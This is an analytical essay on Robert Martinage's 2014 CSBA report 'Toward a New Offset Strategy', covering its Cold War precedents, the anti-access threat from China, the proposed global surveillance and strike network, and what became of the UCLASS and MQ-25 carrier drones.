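# Robert Martinage's 2014 report "Toward a New Offset Strategy"

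## The report and the two Cold War strategies it took as models

In October 2014 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank in Washington, published Robert Martinage's *Toward a New Offset Strategy*. The report proposes how to restore American power projection, the ability to send military force far from home and sustain it there. Martinage thought China, Russia, Iran and others were eroding this ability. They were buying missiles, sensors and air defences that could keep American forces out of a region or restrict their movements once they arrived. Planners call such weapons anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD.

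An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's strength in one area with an advantage, usually a technological one, in another. A country that faces three times as many tanks as it owns can buy more tanks, or it can look for a cheaper way to make its opponent's tanks a poor investment. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, traces this reasoning to the economic idea of comparative advantage, in which one state has the cheap labour for a mass conscript army while another can build tanks or recruit hackers at lower marginal cost. Martinage took two American strategies as models, President Eisenhower's "New Look" of 1953 and the "offset strategy" of the late 1970s. Much of the argument for a third offset strategy depends on how well the first two apply to present conditions.

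### Origins and argument

Andrew Krepinevich founded CSBA in 1993 after 21 years in the Army, according to the author's note in his *Preserving the Balance* (2017). Martinage worked there on wargames and future warfare before he joined the Defense Department in 2009 as a senior official for special operations. He also led a two-year, department-wide effort to plan investment in long-range strike weapons. He was Deputy Under Secretary of the Navy from 2010 to 2013. He then performed the duties of under secretary, and in that role led the development of the Navy Department's 2014 and 2015 budgets. He held the acting post until January 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's coverage of the report.

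According to the same article, Martinage had served at the Navy under Robert Work, who became Deputy Secretary of Defense in 2014, and Pentagon officials suggested that Work had strongly influenced the analysis. Work dated his thinking about offsets to 2012, when he was still at the Navy (NDU Press, 2018). Although Martinage took sole responsibility for the findings, the report was probably not a purely outside critique, since it proposed particular weapons for ideas that already had support near the top of the Pentagon.

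Work went public first, telling students at the National Defense University in August 2014 that a new offset strategy would need new operational concepts and new ways of organising as well as new technology. He said the military would have to manage this "with fewer resources" and a smaller force, as Terri Moon Cronk reported in *NDU Students Should Become 'Strategic-level Leaders'* (2014). In his *"Defense Innovation Days" Opening Keynote* (2014), given to defence contractors in Newport, Rhode Island, on 3 September, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel warned that the country could no longer take its dominance at sea, in the air and in space for granted, and announced that he had asked Work to develop a third offset strategy. Sequestration, the automatic spending cuts required by law, had already hit the department in 2013, and Hagel reminded the audience that it would return in 2016 unless Congress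 acted.

CSBA released Martinage's version less than two months later. In it he argues that the United States cannot afford to answer missiles with missiles, or to buy more of the forces it already has, because pay, medical care and retirement costs are consuming the budget. He says it should instead build on four fields in which it leads, which he calls "core competencies": unmanned systems and automation, long-range and stealthy aircraft, undersea warfare, and the engineering of large linked systems. In his written testimony for *The Role of Maritime and Air Power in DoD's Third Offset Strategy*, he defined the term to include industry, skilled people, training, doctrine and practical experience as well as technology, since rivals find the combination hard to copy. Together, the four would support a worldwide surveillance and strike network.

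Martinage offers the report as a "springboard" for discussion rather than a full national strategy. He excludes nuclear threats, insurgencies, proxy wars and "lawfare", the use of legal claims as an instrument of conflict. When pressed in an interview for Small Wars Journal's *The Third Offset Strategy in Historical Context* (2015), he agreed that China's use of civilian and coast guard vessels to press its claims at sea was a growing concern, but said it lay beyond what an offset strategy should try to solve. The exclusions are reasonable for a paper of this length, but they leave out several of the ways in which China and Russia were gaining ground in 2014.

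### Eisenhower's New Look

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, during the Korean War. The Truman administration had left a National Security Council paper, NSC 141, that called for a large rise in defence spending. Eisenhower distrusted it because he thought Moscow might exhaust the United States by starting one limited war after another at places of its choosing, and he doubted that the economy could sustain wartime budgets indefinitely. That summer, senior officials met at the National War College for Project Solarium to compare ways of containing and deterring the Soviet Union over what they called the "long pull".

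The United States had a nuclear advantage on which it could base a strategy. Martinage cites an estimate that the Soviet Union had 120 nuclear weapons at the time and was adding about 100 a year. The United States had a much larger stock and was adding several hundred a year. American jet bombers could fly from bases in Europe, Asia and North Africa, while the Soviet air force had medium-range propeller bombers and no bases near the United States.

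Solarium led to NSC 162/2, which the administration completed in October 1953. Truman had met aggression in Korea with conventional forces, but under the new strategy Eisenhower threatened "massive retaliatory damage by offensive striking power", using both large and small nuclear weapons. He also stopped promising to fight wherever the enemy attacked. Instead, the United States would choose how and where to retaliate, and its possible targets included the Soviet and Chinese heartlands. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles explained the policy publicly in January 1954, in the speech that made the phrase "massive retaliation" famous. He said the aim was "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost".

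Eisenhower's budgets favoured the Air Force, which received an average of 47 percent of defence appropriations over three budget years, against 29 percent for the Navy and 22 percent for the Army. Most of the benefit went to Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers. In 1956 the administration asked for another $248.5 million to raise B-52 production from 17 aircraft a month to 20, according to *The Next Offset* (2025), an account of both Cold War strategies by CSIS, another Washington think tank. The Army adapted by designing divisions for a nuclear battlefield, possibly inside West Germany. Eisenhower also used cheaper methods. The CIA helped topple governments in Iran and Guatemala, and new alliances in Asia and the Middle East were supposed to supply ground troops under an American nuclear umbrella.

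Massive retaliation became less credible as the Soviet arsenal grew. A threat to answer a limited attack with nuclear strikes is easiest to believe while the other side cannot reply in kind. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb sooner than American officials expected and then built the Tu-95, a bomber that could reach America. In August 1957 it tested an intercontinental missile, and two months later it launched Sputnik. The American nuclear stockpile was still about ten times the size of the Soviet one, and the "missile gap" that the press reported in Moscow's favour did not exist. But the American advantage was no longer enough to convince people that a president would start a nuclear war over a small conventional one. General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, argued for "flexible response", which meant deterring most crises with conventional forces. The Kennedy administration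 adopted this strategy and enlarged the forces in Western Europe.

Martinage still judges the New Look "generally effective" and takes five lessons from it. One is the need to balance nuclear and conventional forces. NSC 162/2 also called for ready conventional forces, and he describes nuclear weapons as a backstop for outnumbered troops, not a complete replacement for them. Another is the value of air power with global reach, which complicates an enemy's defences and reduces dependence on exposed bases. In the later 1950s, he recounts, the Air Force expanded its tanker fleet so that it could move medium-range bombers from Europe back to the continental United States, where a surprise attack was less likely to catch them on the ground. Martinage wanted the military of 2014 to make a similar move.

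The other three lessons have a more mixed record. Martinage recommends asymmetric punishment, which means striking where and how one chooses instead of answering in kind. This part of the New Look lost credibility. A conventional version might avoid this problem, since a president could more plausibly order it, though the targets might still belong to a nuclear power. He also recommends covert action as an affordable option "when used prudently". His examples are two successes, in Iran and Guatemala, and two "major failures", in Syria and Indonesia, which he mentions in a footnote. That is thin support for a general lesson. His last lesson is that alliances matter, both for sharing the burden and for complicating an enemy's plans. Yet the European allies of the 1950s fell short of the ground forces they had pledged, and Washington had to keep more troops in Europe than it had planned and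 rely more heavily on tactical nuclear weapons.

### Brown, Perry and Assault Breaker

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons. In Central Europe, forces of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, outnumbered NATO's by roughly three to one. The United States had also just lost in Vietnam, its economy was weak and defence budgets were tight, but in CSBA's announcement of the report Martinage says that nuclear parity and the Pact's numbers "really drove" what came next.

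Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, and William Perry, his under secretary for research and engineering, chose not to match the Warsaw Pact tank for tank. Brown told Congress that technology could act as a "force multiplier". Perry wanted US forces to be able to see every valuable target on the battlefield at any time, hit directly any target they could see, and destroy any target they could hit. The Pentagon invested in new surveillance aircraft and command systems, precision weapons, stealth, and satellites for navigation, communications and reconnaissance in battle.

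The Warsaw Pact expected to attack in waves, or echelons. NATO's front-line troops might hold the first, but fresh divisions would keep arriving until the line gave way. In an August 1978 memo to Brown, quoted by CSIS, Perry wrote that to stop the second and third echelons with conventional weapons, NATO had to "see deep" and "shoot deep", finding and hitting targets 30 to 50 kilometres behind the front. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started Assault Breaker to find out whether it could combine several separate technologies into a system that did this.

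To see deep, an aircraft would scan the ground with radar from a safe distance outside enemy air defences. The radar would use the aircraft's own motion to build up a detailed picture of the ground, a technique called synthetic aperture radar, and would also pick out moving objects, such as a column of armoured vehicles on its way to the front. High-speed digital links would pass the information on. To shoot deep, DARPA wanted an accurate long-range missile that could move by road, and submunitions (small weapons that guide themselves in the last stage of flight), so that a single strike could destroy many vehicles over a wide area. The services eventually turned these parts into separate programmes. The radar aircraft became the E-8 Joint STARS, the missile became the Army's ATACMS, and the Air Force fielded the submunitions as the Sensor Fuzed Weapon.

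The Army also rewrote its doctrine around the same idea and called the result AirLand Battle. Ground troops would hold the Pact's leading forces while aircraft and missiles broke up the reserves. CSIS gives General Donn Starry and the Army more of the credit than Martinage does, and argues that the concept of operations contributed as much as the hardware.

NATO never had to use this strategy against the Warsaw Pact, so the claim that it strengthened deterrence depends on how Moscow reacted. Soviet commanders took it seriously. They held a huge exercise in 1981, Zapad-81, to work out a response, and Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that the balance was "at the moment not in our favor". In the Small Wars Journal interview, Martinage adds that the Soviets wrote about the problem in their military journals and spent money on countermeasures. This is decent evidence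 that the offset undermined Soviet confidence in a quick victory, but it doesn't show whether Moscow would otherwise have attacked.

The combat test came in 1991, against Iraq. The lopsided American victory persuaded many observers that a revolution in war was under way. Soviet analysts concluded that the Americans had combined reconnaissance, communications and conventional strikes into a single system for the first time, and some of them saw the war as a transition between an old way of fighting and a new one. But Iraq was a far weaker opponent than the one Brown and Perry had in mind. The war also led the United States, for the next two decades, to generally prepare for war by building up large forces at secure bases near the enemy, a habit Martinage wanted it to break.

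Martinage draws four lessons. First, technology can multiply the strength of a smaller force. Second, it can shift a competition into areas where the United States is stronger, a larger claim that the Soviet scramble for countermeasures supports. Third, the United States should keep a "high-low mix" of expensive and cheaper forces, as Brown and Perry did because they knew they could not afford advanced equipment for every unit. Fourth, none of this works without long political commitment. The full set of Assault Breaker capabilities took well over a decade to field, and the programmes survived because successive administrations and Congress kept paying for them. Martinage expected his own network to require at least as much patience, with a first working version in the mid-2020s at the earliest.

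### How far the analogy holds

Martinage himself concedes that the task in 2014 might be harder than it was in the 1970s, and gives three reasons.

The Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one, its growth had been slowing for a decade, and its defence burden was at least twice as heavy, so the long-term trend favoured the United States. A footnote in the report acknowledges that the CIA's estimates at the time made the Soviet economy look stronger than it was. China, by contrast, was growing fast in 2014, and Martinage cites a forecast that its economy would overtake the American one by 2024, which it did not do at market exchange rates. He also noted a good chance that Chinese growth would slow and force hard choices on Beijing. Even so, a rival with money and technical skill can copy an advantage or buy its way around it. CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019),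 which Robert Work co-wrote, later stressed the same contrast with the Soviet Union, saying that China's technological capabilities are growing as rapidly as its economic power.

The geographic situation has also reversed since the Cold War, when the American army in Europe played what Martinage calls a "home game". It lived near the battlefield, in hardened and dispersed bases, and waited for the Soviets to come. Now the United States has to cross an ocean to reach a small number of mostly unhardened bases within range of enemy missiles. It could harden and disperse them, but Martinage expected political resistance to the expense both at home and in the host countries.

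Brown and Perry had one opponent and a fairly narrow problem, too many Soviet ground forces in one part of Europe. Assault Breaker worked as a programme because its designers knew what they had to hit and roughly where it would be. Martinage was writing about several possible opponents with different arsenals, and about simultaneous threats to airfields, ships, aircraft and satellites. As a counterweight, he points to the number of American allies and to the regional rivals that hold China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in check. This is a fair point about the balance of power, but it does little to narrow the engineering problem.

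Hagel's Newport speech includes a fourth difference that Martinage does not list. In the 1950s and 1970s the Pentagon could assume that it would be the source of the decisive inventions. By 2014 much of the progress in robotics, computing and miniaturisation came from commercial companies. Rivals can buy the same technology, which makes it harder to keep the lasting American lead in unmanned systems that the strategy counts on.

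Representative Randy Forbes, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on seapower, told a December 2014 hearing that the 1970s had produced the ideas and the research, but that the money to field the weapons came only with President Reagan's military build-up (House Armed Services Committee, *The Role of Maritime and Air Power in DoD's Third Offset Strategy*, 2015). According to CSIS, the defence budget rose by almost $100 billion between 1981 and January 1985. Forbes warned that unless Congress reversed sequestration, even a brilliant third offset could fall far short.

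Martinage acknowledges in the report that without the Reagan build-up, the US would not have had many of the technologies it used in the 1991 Gulf War. At the hearing he said that he too wanted the spending caps gone, but that an offset strategy was not a way to cope with them and his changes were needed "irrespective of the budget level". This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a shift in spending can be right at any budget and still cost too much at a low one. David Ochmanek of the RAND Corporation, who testified beside him, thought that even a flawlessly executed offset would probably not be enough under the caps. The New Look is a better precedent for Martinage's position, because Eisenhower saved money by shrinking the Army to pay for bombers. But that strategy lost its credibility within a few years, and the later one, which lasted, needed a large increase in spending.

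Some analysts doubt that the precedents apply at all. *The ephemeral offset strategy* (2016), published on The Strategist, the blog of an Australian defence institute, argues that both were products of their times and that neither looks particularly applicable now. CSIS denies that there was anything to offset in the mid-2010s. The Soviet Union had real numerical advantages in both Cold War cases, whereas in 2014 the United States spent $647.8 billion on defence, against $182.1 billion for China and $84.7 billion for Russia.

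Those totals are a poor guide to a war in one place, though, because China could concentrate its forces near its own coast. By CSIS's account, it also had an anti-ship missile with a range of nearly 1,000 miles. Martinage wanted to offset a class of weapons that made it dangerous for American forces to come close, rather than the size of the Chinese military. This stretches the Cold War meaning of "offset," since Eisenhower and Brown led the side with fewer troops and looked for ways to make up for the shortage. In 2014 the United States was the richer side and had the larger arsenal, but much of that arsenal was losing its value near an enemy's shore.

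## The military problem and the proposed surveillance and strike network

Martinage gives four reasons why the American practice of building up forces near the enemy may fail against a well-armed opponent: missiles can hit nearby bases, long-range sensors can track ships at sea, modern air defences can shoot down most American aircraft, and satellites are vulnerable to attack.

### Bases, ships, aircraft and satellites

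Airfields and ports are the simplest targets because they don't move, there are few of them, and an enemy can locate them precisely in peacetime. In 2014 Martinage wrote that China had more than 1,000 short-range ballistic missiles, which could reach every major base in Taiwan and South Korea. By his account, it had only "scores" of the medium-range missiles that could hit Okinawa or mainland Japan, and it could strike Guam only with bombers carrying cruise missiles. His warning about bases was, if anything, too mild, since the Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress on Chinese military power counted about 900 short-range missiles, 1,300 medium-range missiles and 500 intermediate-range missiles, the last of which can reach Guam.

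The loss of ports would soon affect the fleet as well. Supply ships carry fuel and bombs to the carriers from shore depots that usually have no defences. Without those deliveries, Martinage writes, wartime carrier strikes would typically stop within a few days.

Hitting a moving ship far out at sea is harder than hitting a fixed target. Sensors have to find the ship, and a communications network has to pass its position to a missile crew. The missile then has to correct for the ship's movement since launch, pick it out from nearby merchant vessels and get past its defences. Martinage called building such a system a "daunting challenge", but he thought China could already track American warships far into the Western Pacific. China also had the DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit large ships. He expected that within a decade carriers might have to stay away from the Chinese coast by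 roughly three times the combat radius of their Super Hornet fighters. Combat radius is the distance an aircraft can fly out and still return without refuelling.

Among threats to aircraft, Martinage worried most about the spread of air-defense systems such as the Russian S-300. About a dozen countries already had it, and its missiles could reach more than 100 nautical miles. Stealthy aircraft made up less than a tenth of the American surveillance and strike fleet. The fleet also relied heavily on short-range aircraft, and he projected that the Air Force's combat-ready fighters would outnumber its long-range bombers by roughly 10 to 1.

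Fighters with short ranges depend on tankers, which are large and vulnerable. A tanker has to stay beyond the combined range of an enemy fighter and its missiles. For example, if a Chinese fighter can fly 800 nautical miles from its airfield and fire a missile that travels another 100, the tanker has to stay 900 miles from the airfield. An F-35A has a combat radius of about 600 nautical miles, so after refuelling it would have to turn back 300 miles short of that airfield, and even further short of targets inland. Martinage calls this the "tanker tether". He concludes that against China it would rule out an offensive strike role for the entire American fighter force, unless there were a new way to defend the tankers.

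A reader commenting on the Small Wars Journal interview under the name Move Forward doubted that Chinese fighters would get that far, because they would first have to get past Navy destroyers' missiles and American fighters guided by radar aircraft. This is a fair objection to treating the tether as a fixed distance. But American fighters guarding tankers can't attack anything else, so China would gain something from the threat even if it never shot a tanker down.

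American forces also rely on satellites for navigation, reconnaissance and long-distance communications. Jammers for GPS and satellite links were sold openly in 2014, and Russia and China were working on lasers and missiles that could destroy satellites in orbit. Martinage advised planners to expect frequent GPS failures, especially around valuable targets, and to prepare for the complete loss of important satellites.

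He thought these weaknesses could help start a war. In a crisis the United States would rush forces to bases such as those on Okinawa, and China would have a strong incentive to destroy them before they could act. The Chinese missile doctrine he quotes recommends striking "at the first opportunity". David Ochmanek of RAND told the House Armed Services Committee hearing that he had seen this in wargames, where American teams that reinforced a region to strengthen deterrence often ended up "projecting vulnerability" by giving the enemy more targets.

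### How far the threat reaches

Stephen Biddle and Ivan Oelrich challenged the more alarming accounts of A2/AD in *Future Warfare in the Western Pacific* (International Security, 2016). They argued that A2/AD works best near land the defender controls, weakens with distance, and reaches a practical limit at roughly 400 to 600 kilometres. The curve of the earth hides distant ships from ordinary ground radar, and the aircraft and satellites that can see further are easy to attack. Biddle and Oelrich therefore expected a contested zone over much of the East and South China Seas, where neither side could move ships or aircraft freely in wartime, rather than Chinese control of the Western Pacific.

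Move Forward made a similar point about the DF-21D. China's large over-the-horizon radars are easy to identify, and its drones would have to search far out at sea without protection. At the hearing, Andrew Hunter of CSIS concluded from the same weakness that the most cost-effective way to protect carriers was to attack the enemy's ability to find them. Martinage also wanted weapons to attack sensors, but Hunter warned that long-range, stealthy aircraft are expensive and that buying them could help an enemy who wants to drive up American costs.

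The objection is strong for ships but weak for bases, since an enemy doesn't need to search for a runway. It also doesn't help Taiwan much, because Taiwan is about 160 kilometres from the mainland, well inside Biddle and Oelrich's limit. Move Forward also argued that China would have to choose between firing most of its missiles at once, leaving few for American reinforcements, and holding them back while those reinforcements arrived and dispersed. That was a dilemma in 2015, but it is less of one now that China has some 2,700 ballistic missiles below intercontinental range.

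### The price of shooting missiles down

Martinage accepted that the United States had little choice for now but to keep buying missile defences for its most important bases, though he objected that the defender pays more than the attacker. His example was the SM-3, the interceptor that Navy ships would fire at a DF-21D. Henry Hendrix, then a Navy captain, estimated in 2013 that a DF-21D cost about $11 million. The Pentagon was paying about $12 million for an SM-3 Block IB, and more recently it has paid about $28 million for the larger Block IIA. A ship would fire more than one interceptor at each incoming missile, and two Block IBs would cost about twice as much as the DF-21D, while two Block IIAs would cost about five times as much.

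The comparison leaves out the value of what the interceptors protect, and $56 million is a small price for saving an aircraft carrier. But ships have a limited number of launch tubes, and Martinage notes that a tube holding an interceptor can't hold a Tomahawk cruise missile. A fleet can fill so many tubes with interceptors that it has few left for attack. Electronic defences have a different weakness, since jammers and decoys work only until the enemy adapts its sensors.

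Senior officers had similar worries. In November 2014 the heads of the Navy and the Army, Admiral Jonathan Greenert and General Raymond Odierno, asked Hagel for a new missile defence strategy. They wrote that ballistic missile threats "continue to outpace our active defense systems", according to USNI News' *Navy Officials Current BMD Strategy Unsustainable Greenert Asked Hagel for Review* (2015). The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces fired more than 150 interceptors from THAAD, the Army's high-altitude missile defence system, and about 80 SM-3s while helping to defend Israel against Iran for twelve days in June 2025. The THAAD interceptors were nearly a quarter of all those the Pentagon had ever bought. Using so many against Iran, whose arsenal is much less advanced than China's, supports Martinage's case against relying on interceptors, though their shortage now looks at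 least as serious as their price.

### Core competencies

Martinage took the term "core competencies" from business strategy. It covers skills and experience as well as technology, so a weapon alone seldom qualifies. China can build a stealthy aircraft, for example, but Martinage thought it would struggle to match an air force that had spent three decades planning, flying and maintaining stealth missions. He made the same argument about submarine crews and about the Air Force's half-century of refuelling aircraft in flight.

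Martinage's case is less convincing for drones. The American military had spent more than a decade training operators and developing control systems in Iraq, Afghanistan, Pakistan and Yemen, where drones faced little danger from air defences. Some of this experience would be useful in a war with China, but most of the aircraft would not be. Martinage himself sees little use for the Reaper, the armed drone used in those wars, in a dangerous area except to relay messages.

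Artificial intelligence plays a very small part in the plan. The report says in one sentence that the United States is a world leader in AI and machine learning, and that these technologies will make unmanned systems more autonomous and so less dependent on data links that an enemy could cut. Martinage's briefing slides on the report, *Exploiting U.S. Long-Term Advantages to Restore U.S. Global Power Projection Capability*, briefly mention AI and autonomy under unmanned operations. He treats AI as a way to keep a drone working when it loses contact with its operator, and does not list it as a separate competency.

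### The global surveillance and strike network

Martinage wanted to combine these strengths in a global surveillance and strike (GSS) network. It would link aircraft, ships, submarines and sensors around the world, so that one could find a target and another could attack it. He said the network would be balanced, with a mix of cheaper and more advanced forces for different levels of danger. It would be resilient, because it would be spread out, would depend little on nearby bases and could keep working after losing satellites. It would be responsive, able to put surveillance and strike forces in place within hours, or perhaps minutes, of an order. It would also be scalable, so commanders could expand it to cover several regions at once.

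The balance depends on dividing forces by the threats they can survive. Advanced forces can also work in safer areas, but the reverse is rarely true. The table lists some of the roles Martinage assigns.

| Part of the network | Low to medium threat | Medium to high threat |
|---|---|---|
| GPS satellites | Navigation and timing | Backups: better onboard navigation, atomic clocks, GPS-like signals from aircraft |
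| Communications satellites | Links within and between regions | Backup: a chain of aircraft relaying messages |
| Reaper drones | Wide-area surveillance and attack | Relaying messages |
| B-1 and B-52 bombers | Large numbers of precision strikes | Missile attacks on fixed targets from a safe distance |
| Cruisers and destroyers | Air and missile defence close to the enemy | Defence of carriers and distant bases |
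| Proposed stealthy carrier drone | Available if needed | Finding and destroying mobile targets |

Unmanned aircraft would form the core of the network because of their endurance. A B-2 crew can take turns sleeping on the way to a target, but both pilots have to concentrate once they enter enemy airspace, and Martinage describes even five hours there as extreme. A drone refueled in flight could go back and forth between the tanker and the target area for days, until it ran out of weapons. This matters most for hunting mobile missile launchers, which may appear only briefly.

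A stealthy drone that spotted such a launcher would send the location over a data link that is hard to detect. A battle management system would combine this report with others, choose the available aircraft, ship or submarine best placed to attack, and assign it the target. Martinage suggests that further automation could in time free senior officers to think about the wider war.

Martinage calls connecting the network's parts "daunting" and says the network would be orders of magnitude more complex than the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a system for sharing radar data among Navy ships and aircraft. He asserts that the United States has the engineering competence "to pull off such a feat". But the first item on his list of unfinished research is what the command architecture and battle management system should consist of. He also leaves open how many aircraft patrols the network would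 need and how dense the chain of relay aircraft would have to be to replace satellites. Without those answers, nobody could estimate the network's cost or judge whether it would work under attack.

Martinage's solution is a "crawl, walk, run" approach, in which the Pentagon would begin with a few loosely connected regional networks that used existing communications, then add more links and automation over time. This is a sensible way to build a large system, but the early versions would depend on many of the links that he expected an enemy to jam.

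### A war over Taiwan

The report's fullest example of the network in use is a Chinese attempt to land troops on Taiwan, which Martinage considered unlikely. The older American approach would be to build up forces and then drive the invaders out. Martinage wanted to rely more on convincing an enemy that its attack would fail (deterrence by denial) and on threatening it with losses elsewhere that would outweigh any gains (deterrence by punishment).

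Denial would begin as soon as the invasion fleet moved. Allied forces would fire anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles from land. Mines already on the seabed would block the approaches, and bombers, drones and unmanned submarines would lay more. American submarines would attack the transports with torpedoes while stealthy aircraft fired anti-ship missiles and fought for control of the air. These attacks would aim to stop Chinese troops from establishing themselves ashore, because removing them later would be harder. Much of this could begin without large American reinforcements at nearby bases if the mines and allied missiles were in place beforehand.

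Martinage adds that the United States could bomb airfields and mobile missile launchers in China to limit the damage to its allies and its own more distant bases. He admits that this option carries more risk of escalation.

To punish China, American forces would start sinking its surface ships and submarines wherever they were. Chinese leaders worried about their sea routes, and about 80 percent of the country's imported crude oil passed through the Strait of Malacca. Martinage thought the steady loss of expensive warships would "almost certainly" affect the leaders' calculations. Washington would meanwhile offer Beijing a face-saving way to stop and threaten heavier attacks if it refused.

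China has nuclear weapons, so this part of the plan needs a convincing account of how a war would stay limited. Octavian Manea, who interviewed Martinage for Small Wars Journal, asked whether the ability to attack an opponent's forces on its own territory would give both sides a reason to strike first. Martinage replied that deterrence requires a threat the United States can carry out. He also said the greater danger was that vulnerable American bases, ships and satellites already invited a first strike, so making them less vulnerable would make a crisis more stable. In the report, he writes that American nuclear forces would remain as a "backstop" for conventional operations against nuclear-armed opponents.

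Safer American forces would give China less reason to attack early, but a network designed to find and destroy mobile launchers would give China a new reason to fire its missiles before losing them. Martinage recognises this "use them or lose them" pressure in discussing Iran and North Korea. The danger is greater with China because, as he notes, the same branch of its military operated both conventional and nuclear missiles. An American attack on one kind could destroy the other, or appear intended to. His proposal to sink the submarine fleet makes no exception for submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

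Martinage was more cautious about Russia. He told Manea that breaking down its defences around the Baltic would be slow and "fraught with escalatory risk", and that the best option might be to help the Baltic states defend themselves with mobile air defences, coastal defences and advanced mines. For Taiwan, the same reasoning would favour the mines, submarines and allied missiles in his plan over attacks on the Chinese mainland or on Chinese ships far from the invasion. Ochmanek similarly testified to the House Armed Services Committee that the most credible deterrent is one that "confronts the adversary with the prospect of failure".

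## The weapons it would buy and cut, and what became of them

Martinage graded the main aircraft, ships and submarines in a colour-coded table, from green for a weapon that would be useful against any opponent to red for one that could not do the job. He calls the grades subjective and the exercise a "first blush" assessment. By his count, three of the five most versatile systems were not in development in 2014: two stealthy combat drones and an underwater missile container that a submarine would tow into place. The plan depended on these undeveloped systems and on money from programmes that already had contractors, crews and supporters in Congress.

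Several of the weapons Martinage wanted now exist, but this is weak evidence of the report's influence, because the Air Force and Navy had planned some of them before it was published in October 2014. Later decisions that changed existing plans in the direction he recommended would be better evidence, but there are few of them.

### Long-range and unmanned aircraft

Martinage wanted three new stealthy drones. One would do the work of the Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone, in airspace where the Global Hawk would not survive. The other two, the carrier-based N-UCAS and the land-based MQ-X, would be combat aircraft for hunting mobile missile launchers and other mobile targets. They would share sensors, flight controls and commercially derived engines, but the MQ-X could have longer wings and a bigger weapons bay because it would not have to fit on a carrier deck. A new manned bomber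 would attack large numbers of fixed targets.

The Navy already had a carrier drone programme, UCLASS, but the Navy wanted a different kind of aircraft. Martinage explained the disagreement to a House subcommittee three months before his report came out, in *Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) Requirements Assessment* (2014). The Navy's draft requirements called for a drone that could fly for about 14 hours without refuelling, to keep watch around the carrier overnight, when the flight deck is closed. To stay up that long, an aircraft small enough for a carrier needs a shape and engine layout that make it easier to see on radar and leave little room for weapons. The Navy's minimum payload was 1,000 pounds, or about four small bombs.

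Martinage would have accepted 8 to 10 hours of unrefuelled flight in return for much better stealth and a payload of 3,000 to 4,000 pounds. His aircraft would have a combat radius of 1,700 to 2,000 nautical miles, roughly three times that of a Super Hornet, and with refuelling it could stay in the air for 24 to 48 hours. He thought the Navy's version was redundant because the Navy was already buying more than 60 Triton drones to watch the sea. He compared the Navy's attitude to its dominant view between the world wars, that carrier aircraft should spot targets for battleships.

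#### The savings argument

Martinage claimed that the N-UCAS drone would in essence "pay for itself". The Navy buys roughly enough of each type of aircraft to equip all ten of its carrier air wings, even though only some of the carriers are at sea, because pilots have to keep flying when they are ashore. Drones have no pilots who need practice, so he argued that the Navy could buy only enough for the largest number of carriers it could deploy at once, and leave them parked the rest of the time. He estimated that it would need about half as many aircraft and would fly them less than half as often.

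Those two reductions multiply. Suppose ten air wings have 12 manned aircraft each, and each aircraft flies 300 hours a year. Those 120 aircraft would fly 36,000 hours in total. Sixty drones flying fewer than 150 hours each would fly less than 9,000, saving the Navy more than three-quarters of the flying hours, most of the fuel and much of the maintenance.

This argument is good but incomplete. Deck crews and mechanics also need practice with real aircraft, and a carrier has to rehearse with its whole air wing before it deploys. The aircraft that pilots train on in peacetime are also the spares in a war, so a fleet half the size would have far fewer replacements after heavy losses. The saving also has little to do with removing the cockpit. Discussing the new bomber at the House Armed Services Committee hearing, Ochmanek said the extra cost of putting people in the aircraft was "fairly low".

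The dollar figures come from a footnote citing an unpublished internal study by Northrop Grumman, in which Daniel Burg and Drew Martin estimated that replacing the Super Hornet with a drone would save between $16 billion and $56 billion over the life of the fleet. Northrop had built the X-47B, the experimental drone that landed on a carrier in 2013, and hoped to win the UCLASS contract. The company's interest doesn't make the estimate wrong, but the top figure is three and a half times the bottom one, and outsiders could not check the assumptions. Most of the savings would also be spread over decades, while the development costs would have to be paid up front.

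#### From UCLASS to a tanker

Shawn Brimley of CNAS told the same hearing that the UCLASS decision would show how serious the Pentagon was. In February 2016 the Pentagon dropped UCLASS and asked instead for an unmanned tanker, which became the MQ-25 Stingray. Robert Work, the official most closely identified with the third offset, was still deputy secretary when the Pentagon gave up the aircraft that best embodied Martinage's version of it.

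There was a practical case for the tanker, because the Navy was using 20 to 30 percent of its Super Hornet sorties to refuel other Super Hornets, and a drone could take over that work without having to survive Chinese air defences. Martinage had himself pointed out that his design would carry about 20,000 pounds of fuel and make a very efficient tanker. But in 2017 the Navy expected the MQ-25 to add only 300 to 400 miles to its fighters' reach. Even with the tanker, a Super Hornet would not be stealthy, and since it normally flies about 450 miles from the ship, it would still fall short of the coast if the carrier had to stay 1,000 miles away, as Martinage assumed.

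The simpler aircraft has still taken a long time. Boeing won the contract in 2018, and the Navy planned to have the MQ-25 in service by 2024. The first operational aircraft made a two-hour flight over Illinois on 25 April 2026, according to Defense One's *Navy's drone refueler notches first flight* (2026), but according to the Navy's budget documents, the MQ-25 will not enter service before 2029. Army Times (2026) reported that the latest review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found a delay of two and a half years. The Pentagon blamed technical risk in production, changes to the production schedule and a strike.

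The Navy and Boeing signed the first production contract for the MQ-25 in September 2026, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy and Boeing Ink First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026). Seapower Magazine's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026) describes a test that autumn in which the carrier Ronald Reagan controlled an MQ-25 more than 2,100 miles away. By November the Navy was preparing to send the aircraft to a carrier for the first time and was considering wider roles for it, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*.

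The Pentagon test office's *MQ-25* lists two jobs for the aircraft, refuelling and surveillance. Some years ago a Navy official told Congress that it might eventually carry out strikes too, and that drones could make up as much as 40 percent of a future air wing, according to Defense Daily's *MQ-25 May Add ISR And Strike*. However, Martinage warned in 2014 that stealth and a proper weapons bay could not be added later to a drone designed without them.

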